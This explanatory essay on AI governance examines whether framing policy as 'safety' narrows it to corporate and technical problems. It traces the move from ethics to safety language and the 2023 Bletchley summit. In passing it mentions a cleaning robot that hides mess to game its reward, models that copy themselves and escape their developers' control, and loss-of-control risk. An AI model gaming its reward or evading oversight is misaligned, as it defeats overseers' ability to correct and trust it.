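# AI safety as a framing in AI governance, and whether it narrows policy to corporate and technical problems

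## What safety means in AI governance and what it would mean for it to narrow policy

AI safety is the usual name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Governments have discussed AI's risks largely under that name since 2023, and the Bletchley Park summit made it official that November. Critics think the term leads officials to focus on laboratory tests of a few companies' models rather than on work, rights, concentrated power and the damage that AI systems already do. Defenders reply that safety is a public good, which markets undersupply because everyone enjoys it at once, and that people need it whatever their politics.

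Much of the dispute is about how to balance present harms against catastrophic risk. Present harms are harms AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, surveillance, worse working conditions and fraud. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage. It includes existential risk, which threatens human survival or humanity's long-term future. Debate about catastrophic risk centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies make.

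### Five meanings of one word

Engineers have a settled definition of safety, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Society's current values determine what is tolerable, and designers have to allow for misuse they could reasonably foresee. The European Union's AI Act uses the word in roughly this way in the term "safety component", which helps decide whether an AI system counts as high-risk. In July 2026 legislators tightened the term through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), under which a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger would qualify. Software that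 only shortens the wait would qualify only if its malfunction could endanger people or property, which *Article 3* of the AI Act also covers.

Among AI researchers, safety often means getting a model to behave as its makers intend, which they call alignment. The British government funds this research through its Alignment Project, which had some £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Alignment and accident prevention overlap but are not the same. If an employer wants software to weed out union sympathisers, a model that does so is behaving as intended.

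California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53 and enacted in September 2025, focuses on catastrophic risk. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far short of human extinction. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

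Two weeks later California also used the word "safety" for something much closer to consumer protection. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced rules for "companion chatbots", programs that people talk to for company. Operators must have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide, disclose that the conversation is artificial, and remind minors to take breaks. Another 13 bills on children and technology followed in September 2026, including limits on teenagers' use of chatbots. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom describing them as a matter of "our children's safety". These laws address injuries to individual users, which would not together count as the single incident that SB 53 requires, however many there were.

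Security, finally, concerns attackers. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Engineers commonly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate attacks, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows this usage by defining AI safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm. Policy texts seldom make this distinction. SB 53, for example, puts a terrorist's use of a chatbot and a model's escape from its developer's control in the same category.

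Singhal thinks this mixing affects the safety frameworks that frontier companies publish, which set out the model abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. On Singhal's reading, these frameworks deliver security under the name of safety, because the developer draws a boundary around the model and checks that the model stays inside it, but nobody establishes whether society would accept the risk that remains once hospitals, banks and schools are using the model. That is the test in Guide 51 and the concern of system safety, an engineering tradition that looks at a whole organisation and its setting. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly criticises AI companies in defence for proposing broad tests of what a model can do in place of the safety assessments long required for critical equipment. The contrast between security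 and safety is a little too sharp, as Singhal partly concedes, because keeping dangerous tools away from a model can lower real risk regardless of who drew the boundary.

Others define safety broadly. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines it as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend much the same view of the research field, which would include work on bias and privacy as fully as work on bioterrorism. They also collect evidence that leading researchers and organisations often talk as if only catastrophes from future systems counted. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, found a wide range of concerns in the research itself, but described recent debate as narrowed to existential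 risk.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls safety a boundary object, a term that lets different groups work together without agreeing on what it means. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, where safety covers discrimination and independent audits, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could meet either document's standard and fail the other's. Whether "safety" is narrow therefore depends on which meaning a given institution acted on.

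### What a frame does

The standard account of framing comes from the communication scholar Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, and so to promote a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its causes, judge those responsible and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as a problem, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side.

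What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. When the same option was worded as "400 people will die", 22 per cent did.

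A hypothetical hiring tool shows how the four jobs apply to AI. A retail chain buys software that scores job applications. The software marks people down for gaps in their employment, including many women who took time out to raise children. Rejected applicants get no reasons, and the shop managers who used to read the applications no longer see them.

| | As a safety problem | As a rights problem | As a labour problem |
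|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The software scores good applicants badly | Women get unequal treatment and cannot contest it | Management has taken over hiring and staff had no say |
| Cause | Skewed training data and thin testing | A criterion the employer chose to rely on | The employer's freedom to install such tools alone |
| Judgement | A defective product | Unjust discrimination | An unfair use of power |
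| Remedy | Test before sale, retrain, monitor | Reasons, appeal, compensation | Bargaining before adoption, limits on the data collected |

If the vendor retrained the software so that a career gap no longer affected the score, the problem would be solved under the safety description. But a woman the chain turned down last year would still have no compensation, and the shop managers would still be excluded from the process. Wang counts hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities among the systems that do harm while working normally, so a tester would find no malfunction. Wang proposes stronger employment law as one remedy.

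This example uses a broad meaning of safety. Under SB 53's meaning, the tool would not count as a safety problem even if it rejected every woman who applied. Even the broadest meaning has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability aims mainly at justice for people already harmed. Widening "safety" to include bias would therefore bring in some of the rights column but little of the labour column, which is mostly about power.

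A government can choose more than one column, though. The Digital Omnibus, which narrowed the definition of a safety component, also lets more companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The stated reason is to protect people from discrimination.

### Four questions about narrowing

The claim that safety narrows policy is that putting it first limits which harms policymakers consider, what expertise they use, whom they consult or which rules they adopt. A policy could be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another.

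Which harms count is the easiest to check, since laws and mandates list them. In its 2025 press release, the British government also said that the renamed institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But one narrow document is weak evidence that a government's policy as a whole is narrow. Someone who read only SB 53 would conclude that California was concerned only with catastrophic harms, and would miss the chatbot law signed two weeks later. The comparison has to cover everything a government does, including the work of agencies and statutes that never use the word safety.

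Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries affect which researchers are seen as experts and invited into political discussions. If safety is a property of a model, the experts are the people who can test models. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues against this view using the example of Hurricane Katrina. Blaming the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. But nearly 1,400 people died from a combination of the storm, the levee, depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure, and levee engineers can address only some of these causes.

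Including the right knowledge in a report is different from having the affected people present when officials decide. A company can employ a sociologist and consult no workers. The worry about who takes part is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the industry they are meant to control. The Knight essay describes how a similar result can come about without bribery or even lobbying. In what it calls "regulatory managerialism", an idea it takes from the legal scholars Julie Cohen and Ari Waldman, regulators adopt the habits and methods of corporate management, and compliance comes to mean whatever well-resourced firms already do. The essay also reports the opposing view that firms know so much more than governments about their own systems that leaving risk management to them is the only realistic course. Attendance lists and consultation records can show who took part, but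 showing that participation changed a decision requires more evidence.

Safety talk may also narrow the kinds of rules governments adopt. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them define the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. The companion chatbot law requires specific conduct. Other options include licences, liability for damage, bans and bargaining rights for workers. If safety talk narrows policy in this way, we would expect governments that rely on it to keep choosing testing and disclosure when stronger or different instruments are available.

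### Causing neglect and accompanying it

Answering "yes" to all four questions would not show that the safety frame caused the narrowing. The frame causes neglect if officials would have done more about a problem such as hiring discrimination had they described AI's risks differently. But they might have done just as little under any description, perhaps because they wanted investment or because employers opposed new duties. A third factor may also produce both the frame and the neglect. For example, companies that dislike labour rules could promote safety talk while lobbying against those rules.

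Entman's essay supports either account. It uses the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq to describe how a frame can cause neglect through a loop. Political leaders argued over whether to go to war now or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside that frame, so journalists did not treat it as news. Few people therefore came to favour it, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. But Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. He calls the frame in a news story "the imprint of power" because it records which actors and interests competed to dominate the story, and a frame can record that contest without having decided its outcome.

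Several kinds of evidence could separate the two. The cleanest would come from experiments that give randomly chosen people a text about AI catastrophe, give others a different text, and measure how much each group cares about present harms. But people answering a survey don't face the budgets and lobbying that legislators do. Records of attention over time are closer to policy, as long as they are used to compare amounts as well as shares. If a parliament goes from 10 hearings on AI to 100, and the number of those on discrimination rises from 5 to 10, discrimination's share falls from half to a tenth even though it gets twice as many hearings. Drafts and minutes would be better still if they showed officials removing a worker protection because they did not consider it a safety matter.

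If talk of safety crowds out bias, then bias should get more attention once governments drop the word. In an early case, the opposite happened: when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the same announcement ruled out a focus on bias. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute was about as narrow under the old name as under the new one. A critic could fairly answer that "security" is a narrower frame than "safety", and that a better test would be a government that replaced safety with rights.

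## How safety overtook ethics as the main word, 2016 to October 2023

Before 2023, governments mostly discussed AI's risks in terms of ethics, fairness and trustworthiness. In May 2019 the 36 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and six other states signed up to a set of AI principles. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from them. Safety appears in one of the OECD's five headings, "robustness, security and safety". The other four are inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, and accountability.

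### Ethics washing

The European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in April 2019. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 26 of the 52 experts who drafted them came from companies and their lobbying associations, and four were specialists in ethics. One of the experts, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked with a colleague from the retailer Zalando on a list of uses of AI that should be off limits in Europe, such as scoring citizens or automatically identifying people by their faces. Industry members pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and the final text has no non-negotiable principles, but describes "tensions" that developers should weigh and document. Metzinger called this kind of conduct "ethics washing", meaning that companies join debates about ethics in order to delay or prevent laws. In an op-ed, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*,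 he still described the guidelines as the best in the world on the subject.

Company ethics boards did little to answer the charge. In late March 2019 Google named eight outside advisers to an AI ethics board that was to meet four times that year. Its remit included military uses of AI and algorithms that treat groups unequally, according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google dissolved the board just over a week after forming it, as KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* recounts.

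In an essay in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti extends the charge to research funding, arguing that companies paid for work on making machine learning "fair" while funding dried up for work that questioned the systems' effects on society. Critics now say much the same about safety, so the narrowing to corporate and technical problems can't be unique to that word. Bietti also warns against "ethics bashing", the mistake of dismissing moral reasoning because companies misuse it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) repeats the complaint that AI ethics principles were "toothless", but also finds that they were playing a fundamental role in the development of European and American regulation.

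### A small field with a different problem

"Safety", meanwhile, was the name of a small research field. Writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might escape their control and destroy them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning that worry into an engineering agenda. Its authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They described five problems, using a cleaning robot as their main example:

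- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its instructions protects vases.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: its owner has no time to check every job.
- Safe exploration: it should try new cleaning methods, but not a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

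None of the five problems is about who owns the robot or whose job it takes. People who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance thought of themselves as working in entirely separate fields, according to Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*.

Like the AI safety field, OpenAI used the word "safety" from early on. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on the company's website. "Safe" and its variants appeared 121 times in 2019, 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Ethics" and its variants never appeared more than seven times in a year. These are raw totals, so part of the jump in 2023 may only mean that OpenAI published more. Still, OpenAI had hardly used the language of ethics, whereas governments had used it and switched to safety within about a year.

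### ChatGPT and two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. They used software to label about 49,000 sentences with "semantic frames", stock situations with set roles, such as a warning, which has a speaker and a topic. Entman's frames, which define a problem and suggest a remedy, are much broader. Coverage rose tenfold after the launch, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger.

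That fits the idea that ChatGPT's launch shifted the discussion, but the study's window runs to the end of May 2023, so it also covers almost everything else that happened that spring. Ryazanov and colleagues make no causal claim. ChatGPT probably explains the amount of attention better than it explains the choice of the word "safety", because a chatbot that invents facts and repeats prejudices could just as easily have started a year of discussion about ethics.

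Open letters did more to settle what the debate was about. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter was broader than its reputation suggests, as it mentioned propaganda and job automation as well as loss of control, and called for liability for harm caused by AI. Even so, *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how other researchers on AI's social effects objected that it gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harm the industry was already doing.

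On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, published the second letter, a single sentence titled *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). It calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". According to its preamble, the organisers wanted to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, though none of them had signed in March. Unlike the March letter, which would have delayed their companies' work by six months, the May statement did not commit them to any action.

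Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that people using AI could do any harm a rogue machine could, and much sooner. They also thought rules against future rogue systems would entrench the companies whose leaders had signed. In their view, signatories who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should be shutting down data centres, while those who thought the danger was further off should deal first with harms that were already here.

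Many signatories probably believed that work had to start before the danger was close, because its date was uncertain and preparation would take years. The dilemma leaves out this third position. Lazar and colleagues allow for some of this, since they favour precautions against risks that have not yet appeared. Their point about entrenchment doesn't depend on when the danger arrives.

### The Senate and the White House

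On 16 May, two weeks before the May statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. He asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models, safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities (his example was a model that can copy itself and escape) and outside audits. Model evaluation was already the main remedy in his testimony. He also told senators that the benefits of the tools released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) treats this line as typical. It found that 75 documents from three AI companies spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who was accountable. The companies called for regulation selectively and described governance largely as a matter for their own internal committees.

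The Senate testimony partly supports Wilfley and colleagues, who cite it as a case of executives stressing catastrophe and deflecting attention from lost jobs. When senators raised jobs, Altman agreed that AI would affect them, predicted better ones and left the remedy mostly to government. His detailed proposals were all about models. But companies took different positions. At the same hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. Bengio and Russell, both university professors, testified beside him about dangers at least as grave.

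On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, guard their models against theft, help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised research on bias and privacy. The commitments therefore covered a fairly wide range of harms, but they consisted mostly of testing and disclosure and carried no penalties. Most applied only to future models more powerful than any then on the market, which left out existing tools such as hiring software that rejected women.

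President Biden's executive order of 30 October was much broader. "Safe" came first in its title, but it had whole sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, so in Washington, at least, AI policy still covered the older subjects.

### Philanthropy and field-building

Safety researchers were well placed to advise officials who went looking for help. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) traces this to a community that had been growing since the early 2000s. Many of its members came through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the far future. The paper calls this community an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and describes four practices that sustain it.

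Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe four practices of the AI safety community. First, members meet on web forums such as LessWrong and get career advice from organisations such as 80,000 Hours. A sister site, the Alignment Forum, accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, so it substitutes for an academic journal. Second, forecasts of AI progress make the work urgent and attract recruits, especially when progress is faster than forecast. Third, members do research, often as staff at AI companies or at non-profits with effective altruist funding. Fourth, and least important, large cash prizes attract outsiders.

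Donors paid for a good deal of this. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through the FTX Future Fund in 2022, until his exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The people and organisations it had supported were still there the following year. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which one funder asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without suggesting answers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the funder supported, and a quarter named a university group. The funder was evaluating its own work, so the 60 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, but only a very large discount would eliminate the effect.

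This separate system of training, funding and publishing had drawbacks too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who left academia's problems behind may also have lost some of its strengths. Ahmed and colleagues show how the community organised itself and spread its members through companies, universities and policy organisations. The community therefore probably influenced governments, but they do not identify a decision that would have been different without it.

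Philosophers and donors outside the industry built up the concern with catastrophe, although company researchers helped from 2016 on. Non-profit organisations wrote both letters, and the first asked companies to stop their most valuable work. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio dwells on the fortunes and political power at stake in AI, which one wouldn't expect from someone speaking for the industry. The record therefore doesn't support the idea that companies invented AI safety to escape regulation.

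Companies did benefit from talk of extinction. According to Bristow and colleagues, it makes products sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and lets firms ask for regulation of future systems while present ones escape it. But these benefits don't show that companies started the talk. There is a stronger case that they shaped the remedies. Altman helped put licensing and tests for dangerous abilities before Congress, and the July commitments could contain only what seven companies would accept.

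### "AI safety on whose terms?"

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science* that July, made the best-known objection. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office when it produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They pointed out that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models and was planning a summit for the autumn. Funders and officials were therefore setting priorities, and Lazar and Nelson thought the technical agenda was inadequate for addressing the critical questions.

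Their remedy was a "sociotechnical" approach, which treats an AI system as part of a larger system of people, organisations and incentives. For the retail chain whose software marks down applicants with career gaps, a purely technical check would compare the scores of men and women, while a sociotechnical one would also cover whether a manager can overrule the score, whether rejected applicants can find out why, and what the chain gains by leaving things as they are. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) notes that safety engineers have long worked this way, so Lazar and Nelson were in a sense asking AI researchers to adopt an older meaning of safety. They did not dismiss future risks, and held that only this approach could limit both "current and potential dangers".

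The same month, the researcher Aaron Snoswell argued in The Conversation that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists end up deciding which risks and values count. Engineers reply with what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that a demand for justice or inclusion may be right and still not specify a change to make to a model.

In November 2023 researchers from both sides met at Stanford to try out the remedy. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, showed there that a standard argument for technical safety also supports wider participation. Suppose a person cares about many independent features of the world, but a machine maximises a score that includes only some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under mild assumptions, the machine eventually produces outcomes that are arbitrarily bad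 for that person, because it keeps sacrificing the features the score omits to improve the ones it includes. In the same way, routing software that counts only delivery times will keep cutting drivers' rest as long as that saves time.

If each feature is something a different person cares about, the same mathematics applies, and the people whose concerns the designers left out end up worse off than before. Members of the audience questioned the assumption that the features are independent. If what the excluded people want tends to improve along with what the machine is maximising, the harm may never occur.

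At the workshop, Anthropic described an experiment in which it asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. It then trained one model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two performed equally well, and the public's version showed slightly less bias. When Google DeepMind presented a similar project, workshop participants wondered whether a leading developer could run such a process legitimately. People in these studies had a say in how a chatbot should talk, but not in whether anyone should deploy it.

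### Two camps, or more

By the summer of 2023, journalists and many researchers were describing a feud between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow and colleagues described each side's grievances but argued that the sides are largely caricatures. Ethics researchers accused the safety camp of hype, of drawing its members from a narrow and privileged group, and of taking money and attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Safety researchers complained that the ethics camp dismissed loss of control without good arguments and often with insults. They argued that fixing biased algorithms alone would achieve little if uncontrollable AI was coming. Researchers later ran experiments to test whether concern for one set of harms reduces concern for the other.

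Bristow and colleagues find four underlying differences between safety and ethics researchers. First, safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control, while ethics researchers think the probability of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. Second, safety researchers tend to count everyone's welfare equally, including that of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are worst off now. Third, the two camps grew out of different academic cultures and often talk past each other. Fourth, ethics researchers have more faith in developers' ability to prevent the harms they worry about. Views on probability and on values needn't go together. Someone who gives priority to the poorest may also think AI might well escape control, and so have good reason to worry about how that would affect them.

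The camps agree on much else. Both think companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, both want regulation, and they back many of the same proposals. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) found enough overlap to plan joint research on it. If safety research covers any work to reduce harm from AI, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest, most of the ethics camp was already doing it. Plenty of people fit neither camp, including security specialists and open-source developers.

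Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers on AI ethics and safety from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keywords, and mapped who wrote with whom. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two. Still, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The data include 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety had not overtaken ethics in this research, although it had in politics. The sample leaves out preprints and includes two conferences devoted to ethics and fairness, which may inflate the ethics count.

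A similar dispute had already arisen over the European guidelines of 2019. An early draft included a section on long-term risks, such as systems becoming intelligent enough to act independently. Two members of the expert group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta, and only a footnote survived. Metzinger, who had also drafted the red lines and accused the industry of ethics washing, was one of the people behind the section. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with him on passages for the guidelines, expressed disappointment in a blog post, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger thought the long-term scenarios were very unlikely but still wanted them in the document, alongside a ban on scoring citizens.

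## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union issued a joint declaration. On the second day, ten of those countries, the EU and a group of AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models.

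### A wide definition and a narrow agenda

The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing physical, psychological or economic harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether it affects one person or the whole world. Hiring software that rejects women for gaps in their careers would qualify. But officials limited the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, and concentrated on two kinds of risk: misuse, where people use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions.

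The government gave two reasons. The first was that companies might soon release far more powerful models whose abilities even their makers could not predict, so governments needed to talk urgently. The second was that other bodies were already dealing with misinformation, discrimination and mass automation. Officials named the OECD, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of European states), the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. They also pointed to the government's own white paper on AI regulation.

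Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, made the same case on a podcast, where she said that nobody in global discussions had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". Marsh quotes her in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* and objects that plenty of well-funded organisations, many with ties to technology companies, were working almost entirely on frontier AI. Both could be right, since Donelan meant diplomacy and Marsh meant research and advocacy.

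The division of labour covered some harms better than others. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Britain and other countries at the summit welcomed it. But for automation and conditions at work, the government named only the general processes and the white paper.

A week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, which covered much more than the agenda did. It divides risks into misuse, loss of control and "societal harms", the last of which includes false information, jobs and bias. *Frontier AI* explains that deleting race and gender from training data seldom removes bias, because a model can infer them from names and addresses. It also suggests that discrimination is a kind of alignment problem, since the system is doing something its developers did not intend.

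The paper also discusses the economics. Companies may spend too little on safety because much of the harm falls on other people, as with carbon emissions, and because a cautious firm may lose ground to its rivals. The cost of training a frontier model keeps small firms out, and a leading firm can extend its advantage by collecting data from its users. The paper calls catastrophe through loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the May statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written a reply to it. An annex, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, leaves today's risks, such as misinformation, to other publications.

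The summit's agenda covered a narrow range of harms, and its drafters knew what they were leaving out. British officials had already described bias, job losses and market power in print and assigned them to other bodies, so the framing had not hidden these problems from them. Whether leaving them off the agenda amounts to neglect depends largely on what those bodies did.

### Who came and what they discussed

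The guest list, another part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 120 entries besides the host government.

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND Corporation, University of Oxford |
| Industry and related organisations | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, Palantir, techUK |
| Governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
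| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, OECD, Council of Europe |

Companies were not the largest group, but "academia and civil society" is a loose category. More than a third of its entries are universities or parts of universities, and one, Cohere for AI, was the research arm of a company also listed under industry. Both camps that had quarrelled over the summer attended. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had organised the two open letters of 2023, while the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League study harm from systems already in use. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 industry entries and found that half of the 40 were headquartered in the United States.

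No trade union appears anywhere on the list. The technology industry's British trade association, techUK, does.

The programme, published in the same UK government series, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed eight roundtables for the first day. Four were about risks: misuse, unpredictable jumps in ability, loss of control, and the "integration of frontier AI into society", which covered elections, bias, crime and inequality. The other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do, and no roundtable was about work. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts.

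The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) is a set of roundtable summaries agreed with the chairs. The session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", though nobody could rule one out for future models. Participants thought that restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. The session on society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, used stronger language about the present, finding that known frontier AI posed an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality.

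Schaake's group also made the more practical proposals. It wanted governments to clarify how existing privacy, liability and intellectual property law applied to AI, test models in the settings where people use them, set an example through public purchasing, and put ordinary citizens on advisory boards. In the scientists' session, chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, participants called AI safety a sociotechnical challenge that needed social science and warned against the concentration of power that had come with the internet.

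The expertise in the rooms was therefore fairly broad. The projects that governments agreed to afterwards drew on much less of it.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives a good deal of space to ordinary harms. The signatories note that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They recognise a need to address human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, and call all of these issues "critically important" and urgent. They discuss frontier AI only after this, and see a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

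The signatories described both sets of risks as urgent but made different commitments on each. They welcomed other bodies' efforts on rights and bias, and resolved in general terms to cooperate on the "broad range of risks" through existing forums. On frontier risks, they resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation and set an agenda. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country would develop its own policies in response, including more transparency from developers, ways of measuring and testing models, and expertise inside government. They also promised to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024.

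The Bletchley Declaration mentions employment only as one of the areas where AI is used. It does not mention job losses, working conditions or the market power of AI companies, although the British discussion paper had covered jobs and market power the week before.

Even on frontier risks, the countries' promises are weak. They will act "as appropriate", and their approaches may differ according to national circumstances. They also agreed to consider the importance of regulation that is proportionate and "pro-innovation", a term that tends to mean light regulation.

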